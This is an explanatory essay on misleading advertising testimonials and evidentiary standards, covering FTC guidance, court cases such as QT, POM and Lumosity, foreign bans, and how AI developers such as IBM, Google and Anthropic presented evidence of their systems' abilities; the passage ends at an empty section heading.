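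The firm then paid for a telephone survey of 500 adults, carried out in February 2009. Interviewers asked 282 of them to think of advertisements showing how much weight someone had lost on a programme, and to say whether they would expect to lose more, as much or less if they used it themselves. Of these, 69% said less and 5% said more. The other 218 people answered a similar question about money-making programmes, and 77% expected to earn less than the person in the advertisement.

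When the interviewers asked whether results depended on a variety of factors, 93% of the weight-loss group and 81% of the money-making group agreed. The firm also argued that most people who said they expected the same result as the person in the advertisement did not really mean it, because they then qualified their answer. By its count, only about 1% of all respondents expected the same result without qualification.

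The FTC accepted that the survey suggested some scepticism about testimonials, but criticised it in a long footnote to the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009), the notice that ended the safe harbour. It made four criticisms:

- The survey sampled the general public, not people who wanted to lose weight or join a money-making programme. Of those who expected to lose less than the person in the advertisement, 10% explained that they were not very overweight.
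- It asked about testimonials in general and showed nobody an actual advertisement. People may be sceptical in principle and still take a misleading message from a particular advertisement.
- Even so, 31% of the weight-loss group and 24% of the money-making group expected to do at least as well as the person giving the testimonial.
- The question about other factors was leading. It listed how closely a person follows the programme and the person's metabolism, then asked whether people agreed that such things affect results.

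The FTC made the stronger case in this exchange. Kelley Drye's treatment of the people who expected equal results is particularly hard to accept. It cited "As long as you go by the program, you should lose as much" as one of the answers that showed understanding. Someone who says this appears to believe that anyone who follows the instructions can get the advertised result, which is very close to believing that the result is typical.

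The firm fairly criticized the 2003 questionnaire for asking how many other people the product would help, since buyers presumably care more about what it will do for them. But someone who badly overestimates how well other customers do is likely to overestimate their own chances too, even if they expect to do worse than the person in the advertisement.

Diet companies also defended "aspirational" testimonials, which they said motivated people to start losing weight. One company argued that a 150-pound woman knows she will not lose 100 pounds but may see that she could lose 20 or 30. The FTC replied that nobody had submitted evidence of this benefit. People who expect a star customer's results might just as easily get discouraged and give up. An advertisement could also show the star customer and disclose the average result, so readers could still aim higher.

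#### Can anyone know the typical result?

Many companies said they had no way to determine a typical result. Customers differ in age, sex, starting weight and determination, and no one monitors how often they use an exercise machine at home. One trade group asked whether the average should include everyone who signed up or only those who finished.

The FTC answered that companies did not have to find a "typical consumer" or calculate an exact average. They could extrapolate from a well-controlled clinical study, even though customers at home would probably not match the results exactly. The people in the study had to resemble those in the advertisement, so a trial of obese young men would be a poor guide to what older, overweight women could expect. For some products, accepted scientific principles might be enough, such as the rule that losing one pound takes a net deficit of 3,500 calories.

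A company could also narrow the claim. If an advertisement made clear that everyone in it had belonged to a weight-loss clinic for at least a year, the company could disclose the results of customers who had stayed that long. The disclosure had to identify those customers as the basis for the figure. This partly answers the trade group's question, but the figure still leaves out everyone who quit sooner.

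Newer businesses objected that requiring data on typical results would favour companies that were already successful, which could survey thousands of customers when a start-up might have only a few dozen. The FTC conceded in 2008 that the change might make it harder for new companies to use testimonials, but did not think that was necessarily bad. The FTC reasoned that a company without the evidence to write "you will lose 20 pounds in 10 weeks" should not be able to convey the same message through a customer's testimonial. Until it had that evidence, it could promote other things, such as easy menus, or quote a customer who called the product the best they had tried.

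This is the strongest part of the FTC's case, because it does not depend on the details of either experiment. If two advertisements give readers the same message, there is little reason to require evidence for only one. The FTC accepted that costs would rise for companies that had never tracked their customers' results, but it expected most sellers of products with proven effects to have the information already.

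Some diet companies warned that honest businesses would bear these costs while sellers of miracle pills ignored the rule or invented an average. They asked the FTC to exempt programmes based on eating less and exercising more, and to keep prosecuting the worst offenders. The agency said it would keep prosecuting those offenders but refused the exemption, since advertisements for a sound programme can still mislead people about how much weight they are likely to lose.

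#### The free-speech objection

Trade groups also argued that the change would violate the First Amendment. They said some advertisers would stop using true stories because they could not produce the data or feared an investigation, while others would have to pay for research before they could repeat what a customer had said. The groups thought the FTC should first try a less restrictive remedy, such as requiring a larger disclaimer.

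American law gives advertising less protection than political speech. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, the government may freely restrict misleading advertising. It may restrict truthful, lawful advertising only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and goes no further than necessary. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case, a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed the state to require that disclosure.

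The FTC argued that a true story loses its protection if the advertisement as a whole gives readers a false idea of what to expect. It also pointed out that it was asking advertisers for more information, not banning anyone's story. As for a larger disclaimer, the 2003 experiment had already used bold type and a box on every page, and many people still believed the benefits were typical.

But the FTC could not rule out that a strong disclaimer might work in a particular advertisement, and an advertiser with good tests showing that its ad did not mislead readers could avoid enforcement action. Trade groups replied that no company would take the risk, because the agency relied so heavily on its own studies. They were probably right about most small companies, since a reliable consumer test might cost them more than the advertisement.

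### What the 2009 Guides changed

The revised Guides took effect on December 1, 2009. If a company's testimonials implied typical results and it had no evidence that the results were typical, it now had to disclose the generally expected performance and have evidence for that figure. Companies could still legally use "results not typical", but the disclaimer no longer provided a safe harbour. The current Guides, from 2023, keep this approach.

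The new version was more lenient in one respect. In 1980 the FTC had said that a testimonial about a key feature "will" convey a claim about typical results, but now it said only that such a testimonial "will likely" do so. The agency gave the example of a casino that advertises a $100,000 slot-machine winner. Most people understand enough about gambling not to expect the same result.

The FTC also applied the Guides to people who praise products online. A blogger whom the seller pays is an endorser, but someone who buys a product with their own money and recommends it on a blog is not. Whether a blogger who receives only free products is an endorser depends partly on how valuable the products are and how regularly they arrive.

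BzzAgent, which ran a word-of-mouth marketing programme, objected that its participants were free to say whatever they liked, or nothing. It compared them to supermarket shoppers who try a free sample and perhaps tell their friends. The FTC saw an important difference, because a supermarket gives out samples to persuade the person tasting them to buy the product, while a word-of-mouth programme gives people products so that they will influence others.

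Companies also complained that they would be responsible for statements they could not control. The FTC answered that a company that sponsors a reviewer's praise takes on the risk that the reviewer will exaggerate or hide their connection to the company. It would consider how well the company had instructed its reviewers and monitored what they said when deciding whether to act.

### Stories, statistics and opinions

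Later research helps explain why scepticism protects people less than the industry had assumed. Taha and Petrocelli describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer on mutual fund advertisements. The great majority of participants believed that a large fund company would advertise its better-performing funds, but seeing the selected results made people more willing to invest anyway.

Psychologists call this selection neglect. People may know that an advertiser has chosen its best cases but still give them too much weight. To correct for the selection, they would have to imagine all the customers the advertisement leaves out, while the successful customer appears with a name and a photograph. Even a number that people know to be unreliable can pull their own estimate towards it, an effect known as anchoring. This may be why so many readers of the diet advertisement expected to lose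 20 pounds after learning that the average was 10.

The 2009 Guides treated opinions differently from results. If an advertisement shows three people praising a film as they leave the cinema, the FTC assumes that viewers will take their comments as personal opinions, so the studio needs no evidence that most people liked it. Taha and Petrocelli tested this assumption in two experiments, which also directly compared the influence of a customer's story with that of a statistic.

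In the first experiment, 658 American adults read an online advertisement for Nino's, a fictional brand of frozen pizza. In half the versions, a customer said it tasted as good as restaurant pizza. Some versions reported a survey in which most people who tried Nino's agreed, others reported one in which most did not, and the rest mentioned no survey.

Adding a testimonial to an advertisement without a survey increased the share of people who said they would buy the pizza from 62% to 81%. When the advertisement also included a survey showing that most people disagreed with the customer, only 42% said they would buy it, so the survey more than cancelled the testimonial's effect.

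The favourable survey, by contrast, had no significant effect. Taha and Petrocelli concluded that people had already assumed the testimonial was typical, so they learned nothing new from a survey showing that most customers agreed. That is plausible, but the effect of the surveys on people's intention to buy did not differ significantly between advertisements with and without the testimonial. If a favourable survey added little even without the testimonial, people may instead have expected a company to report good news about itself.

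One result offers some more direct support for their view. The researchers asked people how many of 100 typical customers would think the pizza at least as good as a restaurant's, and combined the answers with two ratings of its taste. The combined score was higher among people who had seen the testimonial.

The second experiment mostly supported the FTC's assumption. In it, 619 adults read an advertisement for Crystal Cruises, a real cruise line, in which a couple called it the best of the many they had tried. The testimonial had no significant effect on people's willingness to book or their opinion of the cruise line. Adding a favourable survey to the testimonial increased the share who would book from 79% to 87%, and adding an unfavourable one reduced it to 37%.

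Taha and Petrocelli suggest that people think harder about an expensive holiday than about a frozen pizza, and so give less weight to one couple's opinion. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the products, the people quoted and the wording of the claims differed along with the price. Participants also earned 50 cents to read an advertisement closely, while people considering a real cruise would probably look up independent reviews.

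The authors nevertheless proposed that the FTC treat opinions like results, so that a company quoting an unusually favourable opinion would have to disclose the typical one. Advertising trade groups had objected to this in 2007, when the FTC was considering changes to the Guides. They warned that film makers, game makers and restaurants would have to study how much people liked their products before quoting a single satisfied customer. The FTC replied in 2008 that it had no such plan, and that a company would need a survey only for a claim such as "preferred 2-1 over the best-selling video game".

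## Testimonials and proof in health advertising since 2008

In January 2008, while the FTC was deciding whether to keep the safe harbour for "results not typical", a federal appeals court considered whether testimonials can prove that a product works. The case concerned the Q-Ray Ionized Bracelet, which a company called QT advertised as a treatment for chronic pain. According to the FTC, QT charged between $49.95 and $249.95 for a bracelet, a mark-up of more than 650%. It sold $87 million worth while its infomercials ran on cable television.

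Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc.* (2008), said that testimonials "are not a form of proof" because most of them assume that whatever followed a treatment happened because of it. He illustrated this with the old joke about a person who snaps their fingers to keep elephants out of a big city. Testimonials about prevention are especially open to this objection, since a customer who never had a problem cannot tell whether the product prevented it.

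QT also had a study that compared its bracelets with "inactive" ones. Patients reported the same modest relief from both, which is what a placebo effect would produce. QT argued that this relief was a real benefit, and that its false claims were necessary because a placebo works only if people believe in it. Easterbrook answered that the FTC Act has no exception for "beneficial deceit." A sugar pill could give the same relief for almost nothing, and someone who trusts a $200 bracelet may pass up a one-cent aspirin that works better. He accepted that a vague promise of less pain might be true because of the placebo effect, but QT had promised much more, including that each bracelet remembered its first owner and would not work for anyone else.

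The trial judge had found that claims like QT's needed at least one well-conducted, randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind trial. QT objected that this was too strict, and the appeals court agreed that the law does not always require such a trial. Easterbrook gave the example of a bandage treated with iodine. Its seller can advertise, without running a trial, that it reduces the risk of infection, because iodine kills bacteria and a bandage keeps dirt out of a cut. He also thought nobody should have to spend $1 million to verify a claim worth only $10,000.

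QT lost anyway. There was no known scientific reason to think its bracelet would relieve pain, and the company had told customers that the relief was "test-proven" without a reliable test. "Proof is what separates an effect new to science from a swindle," Easterbrook wrote. The court upheld an order that, according to the FTC, made the defendants give up almost $16 million in profits and pay up to $87 million in refunds overall.

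Easterbrook wrote in the opinion that the FTC has to prove an advertiser's statements false, which is hard to reconcile with earlier law. Under the FTC's 1972 Pfizer decision, a seller without a reasonable basis for a claim breaks the law even if the product works. The opinion does not discuss that rule. The difference mattered little to QT, which was still selling the bracelet when the court ruled, by then with what Easterbrook called "testimonials and vaporous statements."

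### How many trials a health claim needs

Over the next few years the FTC often demanded more evidence than Easterbrook had thought necessary. Its orders typically required at least two clinical studies for claims about conditions such as arthritis and diabetes, and a single study only for minor problems such as head lice, according to Ad Law Access' *FTC Releases a Second Order Requiring Preservation of Records from Clinical Trials* (2014). The commissioners disagreed about this. Edith Ramirez and Julie Brill supported requiring two studies for many health claims, while Maureen Ohlhausen refused to back "a de facto two-RCT standard" for foods and other fairly safe products. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

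One argument for a second trial is statistical. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one trial in 40 of a useless product will appear to show a benefit by chance. Two independent trials will both appear to show one about once in 1,600. But a second trial can double the cost, and one large, careful trial may be better evidence than two small ones.

*POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a U.S. Court of Appeals case, concerned advertisements for POM's pomegranate juice and supplements that made claims about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC had found the advertising misleading and ordered POM not to claim that a product treats or prevents any disease without at least two randomised, controlled human trials showing statistically significant results.

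The court upheld the finding that POM had misled consumers and agreed that the FTC could require one such trial. It rejected the blanket requirement for two trials on First Amendment grounds because the agency had not adequately justified it. One excellent trial might support a claim, especially alongside other research, and making the seller wait for a second could deprive people of useful and truthful information.

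In December 2022 the FTC's staff replaced their 1998 advice on dietary supplements with guidance covering nearly all health products, including apps. McDermott's *After Almost 25 Years, FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023) explains that the staff generally expect randomised controlled trials in people but set no minimum number. Observational studies, which follow people without assigning them a treatment, can be enough if a trial is not feasible and experts accept them as a substitute. The staff also warned against searching a failed study's data for a favourable result. Hunton's *FTC Revises Longstanding Dietary Supplement Guide to Cover All Health Products* says that anecdotal evidence, including surveys of customers' experiences, is never enough to support a claim about a health product's effects.

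Lawyers for the industry replied that the FTC staff were trying to change the law without going to court or asking for public comment. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* (2022) argues this at length. The 1998 advice had called well-controlled human studies the most reliable evidence, but also allowed companies to use animal, laboratory and observational research. The firm pointed to a case in which the government had failed to show that Bayer needed more than its review of published studies to promote a probiotic for digestive health. The staff dismissed that case as a dispute over an earlier order against Bayer. Kelley Drye answered that the order used the same definition of competent and reliable scientific evidence as the new guidance.

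The firm disclosed that it was defending the supplement company Quincy Bioscience in a case over the same issue, so it had an interest in the outcome. It correctly said that staff guidance is not law and that neither *QT* nor *POM* supports requiring a trial for every health claim. But it overstated the guidance when it wrote that trials were now the only evidence the staff would accept. The sentence it quoted begins "as a general matter", and the firm also described the exception for observational studies.

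Kelley Drye also warned that the staff's suspicion of unplanned analyses could discourage discoveries like penicillin and Viagra, which began with incidental findings. But an incidental finding is a good reason to run a new study, and Viagra went through controlled trials for its new use before it went on sale. None of the firm's objections would help a seller who has only testimonials, since all the evidence it wanted the FTC to keep accepting was scientific research.

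### The endorsement Guides since 2023

The FTC revised its endorsement Guides again in July 2023. They contain dozens of fictional advertisements, many involving sellers who disclose something true but unhelpful. In one, three homeowners report that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, though fewer than 20% of buyers save as much as $100. The FTC considers "results not typical" inadequate here and would expect a disclosure such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month." The average must also reflect the advertisement's audience, so a national advertisement would mislead people in the north if its figure came from southern customers who had saved much more.

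The best results for the fictional diet shake pull up the mean, so the FTC suggests disclosing the median. It rejects a figure that leaves out the dropouts. It also rejects "between 10 and 50 pounds" because the range is too wide to tell anyone what to expect. An average of "1-2 pounds per week" suggests a loss of 26 to 52 pounds over six months, but women who use the shake for that long typically lose 15.

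A seller that discloses the average result must still prove that its product can cause the results described in its testimonials. In another example, two people credit a product with reducing their cholesterol by 120 and 130 points, and the advertisement discloses that a good study found an average reduction of 15%. The disclosure corrects the impression that such large drops are typical, but the seller still needs scientific evidence that the product can cause a 130-point drop without any change in lifestyle.

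Endorsements can also go out of date. The Guides describe a building contractor who praises an exterior paint for drying quickly and lasting well. If the manufacturer changes the formula so that one coat is enough, then before running the advertisement again it has to ask whether the contractor would still use the paint and holds the same view. The contractor's old social media post can stay up if its date is clear, but the manufacturer has to check with the contractor before sharing it. The same issue arises if a software company keeps quoting a customer who tried an earlier version.

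#### Experts and people with something to gain

Expert endorsers must have examined the product as thoroughly as others with their expertise would think necessary. A doctor who promises that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points cannot rely on letters from satisfied patients. If the doctor did, both the doctor and the company would be liable.

Experts are less likely to be liable for a false claim if the company deceived them. In one example, a paid dermatologist calls an acne treatment "clinically proven" after reading a study with obvious and serious flaws. The dermatologist is liable because an expert should have noticed the flaws. If the study had looked sound but the company had hidden a larger and better one that found no significant improvement, only the company would be liable.

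An expert's choice can also be genuine but irrelevant to ordinary buyers. For example, a drug maker might truthfully advertise that a large hospital chose its product over the competition, when the hospital chose it because each dose came in a separate package. Ordinary buyers cannot get that packaging, and the advertisement does not mention it, so they would probably assume the hospital thought the drug worked better.

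Whether a company must disclose a material connection depends on what the audience already expects. Viewers assume that a doctor in a television advertisement has received a fee, so the company need not disclose it. The company must disclose that the doctor owns part of it or receives a share of its sales, because viewers would not expect that. A drug company that pays much of the cost of an outside study must disclose the funding when it advertises the results, even if the researchers designed and ran the study themselves.

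If a manufacturer pays customers $20 each for positive reviews, the reviews are deceptive even if they disclose the payment, because the customers had to write something positive to get paid. According to the FTC's notice accompanying the revised Guides, a company that retweets a stranger's praise is also responsible for it.

### Lumosity

The FTC's 2016 case against Lumos Labs combined many of these issues, and it concerned software. Its product, Lumosity, was a subscription service with more than 40 short video games for "brain training". Subscriptions ranged from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for a lifetime. Lumos recommended playing for 10 to 15 minutes several days a week. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes a campaign that ran on 44 television networks, on radio and in podcasts. The company also bought hundreds of search keywords,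 including terms related to dementia and Alzheimer's disease.

Lumosity's website presented customer testimonials alongside scientific studies. On a page from June 2013, the company said that more than 35 million users trusted the service, and quoted one who said it had made him a better programmer. The same page summarised a study of 1,204 students, another of 18 girls with Turner syndrome (a genetic disorder that can affect mathematical ability), and a third in which 16 older adults with mild cognitive impairment trained on the games. A reader could easily conclude that researchers had confirmed the customers' claims.

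Some of the stories concerned serious conditions. The company promoted its course for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with a message from a 20-year-old student who had the condition. After about two weeks of intensive training, the student reported reading almost twice as fast and fighting much better in taekwondo matches, and hoped that more training would allow them to take less medication. If the games did not treat ADHD, someone who followed that example could give up a drug that was working.

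Other testimonials described improvements that had obvious alternative explanations. John P. started practicing mixed martial arts in early April and using Lumosity in early June. He reported that most of his progress had come since June, but by then he had also been practicing for two months. A lacrosse goalkeeper credited Lumosity with better reactions, attention and test scores, and added, "Without Lumosity I wouldn't be this successful!" Neither of them could know how they would have done without the games.

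#### The prize contests

Lumos's marketing featured 160 testimonials, 46 of which (29%) came from contests with prizes that included an iPad, a trip to San Francisco and a lifetime subscription. Mondaq's *Contest Prizes, Endorsements and Testimonials* reports that one contest required people to answer a set list of questions in a YouTube video. The FTC alleged that Lumos had not adequately disclosed that these testimonials came from prize contests, and that readers would have given them less weight if they had known.

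Prizes give people a reason to exaggerate, but the contests also favored people who believed the training had worked. Lumos opened its 2012 contest for athletes by asking, "Has Lumosity training helped YOU become a better athlete?" Athletes who had trained for months without improving had no success story to submit. If Lumos had disclosed the prizes, readers would have known why the winners wrote in, but not how many other athletes had noticed no benefit.

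The FTC brought five charges. Three alleged false or unsupported claims about performance in daily life, school, work and sport; about memory loss and dementia in old age; and about conditions such as ADHD, stroke and brain injury. The fourth accused the company of falsely claiming that scientific studies proved many of these benefits. Only the fifth, over the undisclosed contests, was specifically about testimonials. The FTC did not charge that the stories were atypical. But it listed several of them, including the student's, among the advertisements behind the first four charges, so it treated them as claims by the company.

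#### What the settlement required

Lumos and its two founders settled in January 2016 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) imposed a $50 million judgment, but the company had to pay only $2 million. The FTC suspended the rest because of the company's financial condition.

The order set different standards of evidence for different claims. Lumos needed randomised and controlled tests on people before it could claim that its games improved performance at school, at work or in sport, protected against memory loss, or helped with a health condition. The tests had to be blinded "to the maximum extent practicable", which was sensible because players can see what game they are playing. According to Kelley Drye's *The Carrot and the Stick*, a similar order about Ultimeyes, an app that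 its makers promoted as improving eyesight, required double-blind testing without that qualification.

To claim other benefits, including better performance of everyday tasks, Lumos needed sound scientific evidence but not necessarily a randomised trial. It could use testimonials if they reflected the endorsers' real experiences and it disclosed any material connection to the endorsers, including a prize contest.

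Health Data Management's *Cognitive Training Vendor Pays $2M to Settle Deceptive Advertising Charges* reports that Lumos described the settlement as a "reflection of marketing language that has been discontinued" and denied that it had anything to do with the rigour of the company's research. The denial was only partly true, because although the FTC had not accused Lumos of faking a study, it had alleged that the studies did not prove what the company claimed.

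The company sent more than 13,000 refund cheques worth over $1.9 million, or roughly $145 each, according to Entis (2016), in *'Brain Game'-Maker Lumosity Forges Ahead After Reaching a $2 Million Settlement*. Only people who had spent at least $239 qualified, which excluded most paying customers. Steve Berkowitz, the new chief executive, said that many users had called or emailed to express support. Their support is good evidence that they enjoyed the games, but little evidence that the games improved their memory.

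#### Better at the game, or better at anything else?

The scientific dispute was mostly about transfer, or whether practice at one task improves performance at others. Almost anyone gets better at a game by playing it, but Lumos needed to show that the improvement carried over to tests people had not practised and then to work, school or daily life. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill* (2016), Brill warned companies not to imply without evidence that gains in a game bring real-world benefits.

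Lumos did have a large randomised trial, published in 2015. *A Systematic Review of Commercial Cognitive Training Devices* reports that, among its 4,715 participants, those who trained with Lumosity improved more on tests of memory, attention and other mental skills than those who did crossword puzzles. But all the participants were already Lumosity users, whom the company compensated with membership, so they may have expected the games to help. The trial also did not show that anyone did better at work.

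Smaller studies gave mixed results. *The potential competency outcome of vigorous brain training game in the elderly* describes a study in which older adults played either Lumosity or the ordinary computer games The Sims and SimCity. The Lumosity players did at most marginally better on tasks they had not practised. *Computer-assisted cognitive rehabilitation in neurological patients* reports a study of 20 stroke survivors who found the games easy to use but showed no improvement in everyday memory. It also describes promising results in 183 people with multiple sclerosis. These findings don't rule out a benefit, but they fall well short of supporting the claims about dementia, careers and sport.

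Scientists also disagreed publicly about brain training. Entis reports that 70 signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the industry's claims, and that about 100 then signed a reply defending the evidence. Neither the number of signatures nor the number of satisfied users could settle whether brain training works.

#### A trial of the ADHD claim

Lumos later tested a version of the games on adults with ADHD, much as the FTC's order would have required. For nine weeks, participants used either this version or a sham that served as a placebo. The trial was randomised and double-blind, according to the company's summary in the clearance documents from the FDA (2025). In June 2025 the FDA cleared this version as a prescription treatment for improving attention in adults aged 22 to 55.

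On the main measure, a computer test of attention, the treatment group improved by an average of 1.09 points and the sham group by 0.30. After rounding, the difference was 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.41), which was statistically significant but small. Specialists consider 1.4 points the smallest change that matters to a patient, and the treatment group's average gain was below that even before subtracting the sham group's.

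The trial enrolled 560 people, but the analysis covered only the 456 who finished the programme and final tests. The company called these 456 the "intent-to-treat" population, a term that normally covers everyone assigned to a group, whether or not they finish. About 19% were missing from each group, so dropouts probably did not favour the treatment in an obvious way. Still, the result describes people who completed nine weeks of training, and someone who starts the programme may not finish it.

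Blinded clinicians rated the treatment group as more improved overall, but several other measures of symptoms and daily functioning did not differ significantly between the groups. The FDA's approved wording includes a warning that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity." A reader of the student's story might have expected much broader benefits.

Lumosity's *Evidence Summary*, the company's page for the public, gives the sham group's result only for the attention test. It advertises an average gain of 8.7 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire and reports that clinicians rated 32.1% of users "much improved". The summary in the FDA's file gives the same percentage as "very much improved". Without the sham group's results, the page's figures have the same weakness as a before-and-after testimonial, even though they come from a controlled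 trial.

### What a misleading testimonial can cost

The FTC obtained money from both QT and Lumos under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, courts had also let it use this section to get refunds and make sellers give up their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorise these monetary remedies. The FTC can still use the section to stop a misleading advertisement, but it needs another legal route to recover customers' money.

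One such route, though slower, is for the FTC to win a case before its own administrative judge and commissioners and then go to court for refunds. In court, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It could probably have shown this against QT, whose bracelet the trial judge described as part of a scheme to defraud people. But Lumos could have pointed to published studies and argued that it had honestly misjudged them.

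The FTC has also tried to make more companies liable for civil penalties (fines). It can seek them from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already found unlawful in a contested administrative case, even if that case was against someone else. A settlement such as Lumosity's does not count. The FTC sends companies notices describing the earlier decisions so that they cannot later claim they did not know the law. A notice does not accuse the company of wrongdoing. In April 2023 the agency sent notices about unsupported product claims to almost 700 companies, many of them sellers of supplements and non-prescription drugs, and warned of penalties of up to $50,120 per violation.

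A federal rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It prohibits fake testimonials, including AI-generated ones, and testimonials that misrepresent someone's experience with a product. It also prohibits paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and restricts undisclosed reviews by company insiders. A knowing violation can lead to a fine of more than $50,000. The FTC can also seek refunds in court for violations without first winning an administrative case.

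But the rule does not cover true stories about unusually good results, which are the most common way for testimonials to mislead. The FTC still has to challenge those under section 5, as it did before. A first offender that has not received a notice will usually be ordered to stop but not fined.

### Countries that ban some testimonials

Some legal systems avoid arguments about typical results by prohibiting certain health testimonials. The European Union's 2001 directive on medicines bans advertising prescription drugs to the public. Advertisements for other medicines may not refer to recommendations by scientists, health professionals or celebrities who could encourage people to take them. The restriction on recommendations applies even if an expert has evaluated the medicine properly, whereas the United States allows such endorsements.

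The directive is less strict about ordinary patients. It allows some of their stories but prohibits detailed case histories that could lead people to misdiagnose themselves, as well as improper, alarming or misleading claims of recovery.

Australia has a broader rule for health services. Its Health Practitioner Regulation National Law prohibits testimonials in advertisements for the services of regulated professions such as medicine, dentistry and physiotherapy. A surgeon cannot quote a grateful patient in an advertisement, even if the story is true and the result is typical. Patients can still post reviews on websites that the surgeon does not control.

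A ban is easier to enforce than the American rules, because the regulator does not have to work out what readers understood or what most patients experienced. It also stops sellers from choosing which patients the public hears from. But it prevents clinics with good results from using accurate and representative stories to explain what treatment is like, and patients may have to rely on online reviews that nobody has checked.

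## How AI developers present evidence to the public, 2011 to 2026

In February 2011 IBM's AI system Watson beat two former champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on national television. IBM then adapted Watson for medicine, and one of the resulting products, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid.

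The quiz was a real test, with opponents and a score, but it covered general knowledge. For the medical version, IBM relied heavily on its hospital partners' reputation and on large numbers. In 2013 it announced that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages of text from journals and clinical trials. The figures covered only what went into the system, but hospitals also needed to know whether its advice was good and whether patients did better when their doctors used it.

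Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz investigated IBM's Watson for Oncology for the health news site STAT in 2017 and found that IBM had published no research on how the product affected doctors or patients. In July 2018 they reported on internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017, which described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." According to the presentations, the problem was the system's training. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught it mostly with invented patients, ranging from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, so its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists.

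In one case, the software suggested giving a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was a test, not advice about a real patient, and the presentations reported no harm to patients. They also included a complaint from a doctor at a Florida hospital, who told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

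These complaints were anecdotes too, but on the question of safety one dangerous recommendation was better evidence than any number of satisfied hospitals.

The studies that followed mostly measured concordance, meaning how often Watson's recommendations matched those of a hospital's own doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) reported agreement in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. They counted a case as agreement if the doctors' choice was among the treatments Watson listed as recommended or worth considering. The hospital's doctors also reviewed the disagreements a second time, without knowing what Watson had recommended, to allow for treatments that had since become available. That was reasonable, but reviewing only the disagreements could only raise the figure.

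Results elsewhere were less favorable. Lee and colleagues (2018) found that Watson's recommended treatment matched the doctors' choice for 48.9% of 656 colon cancer patients at a South Korean hospital. In a Chinese study by Zhou and colleagues (2019), agreement ranged from 96% for ovarian cancer to 12% for stomach cancer, partly because Chinese and American doctors treat stomach cancer differently. A seller who quoted only the Bengaluru result, though accurate, would have misled a hospital in Seoul about how often Watson would agree with its doctors.

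Even perfect agreement between Watson and the doctors would not have shown that the product helped. If Watson always recommended what the doctors had already chosen, it could save them time but couldn't improve their decisions. If it disagreed, finding out who was right would have taken a trial that followed patients. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

### A video of something that did not quite happen

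Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video in which a person seemed to talk to the AI while drawing, moving objects and making gestures. At one point the person silently made three hand shapes, and Gemini recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors.

Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported the next day that no such conversation had taken place. Google's staff had shown Gemini still images from the footage and typed their questions. Google had explained some of this in a separate post for developers. For the hand game, the staff had given Gemini all three pictures together, asked what the person was doing and added a hint that it was a game.

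Google replied that the prompts and answers were real, though shortened. The video's YouTube description also disclosed that Google had cut the delays and trimmed the model's answers, but anyone who read it would still have thought that Gemini was watching live video and listening to speech. The model could identify the game from three photographs and a hint, which is a fairly modest existence claim, but most viewers would have taken the video as proof of a much more impressive ability.

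Google was more careful in May 2024, when it showed a prototype assistant called Project Astra and said it had filmed the demonstration in continuous takes and in real time. That answered the earlier criticism, but Google did not say how many takes it had filmed.

### Who gets quoted at a launch

By 2026, developers were publishing far more detailed evidence, but they still featured customers' stories prominently. The quotations in Anthropic's post on Fable 5 were unusually quantitative, and five included a test score. In its February 2026 article on early access to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic quoted six people from four companies. Only Garrett Serviss of bolt.new gave a number related to performance, and only Ben Lafferty, an engineer at the online shopping company Shopify, explained how the work had been checked.

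Lafferty asked the model to translate a large code library from one programming language to another. It translated almost all of the library in one attempt, checking its version against the original's tests. This is a good anecdote because other engineers could run the same tests.

Serviss's use of plurals shows how a story can grow as people retell it. In the article, the five or more failed attempts involve one bug and one previous model. In the version told by Serviss, who was the company's vice-president of marketing, Opus 4.6 "diagnosed bugs on the first try" that "previous models" had failed to solve. There may have been several bugs, but the article describes only one.

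Another Shopify engineer, Paulo Arruda, asked the model to move something from one page into a menu. It did, and it also added many details that Arruda had not requested but was delighted to get. Someone with stricter requirements might have called that a fault. By September, Anthropic was advertising that a newer model follows instructions precisely and "stays in scope." Customers can like opposite behaviors, so a testimonial from one satisfied customer does not show that another would be satisfied.

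The legal AI company Harvey supplied both a benchmark result and a testimonial. Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on Harvey's benchmark of legal work, with perfect marks on 40% of the tasks. One of Harvey's lawyers also ran a single query and found the answer "smart and analytical, like it's actually thinking." Anthropic called the agreement between the test and the expert a strong signal. But nearly all of the evidence came from the test, since one query adds very little to a whole benchmark.

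#### Three launches in autumn 2026

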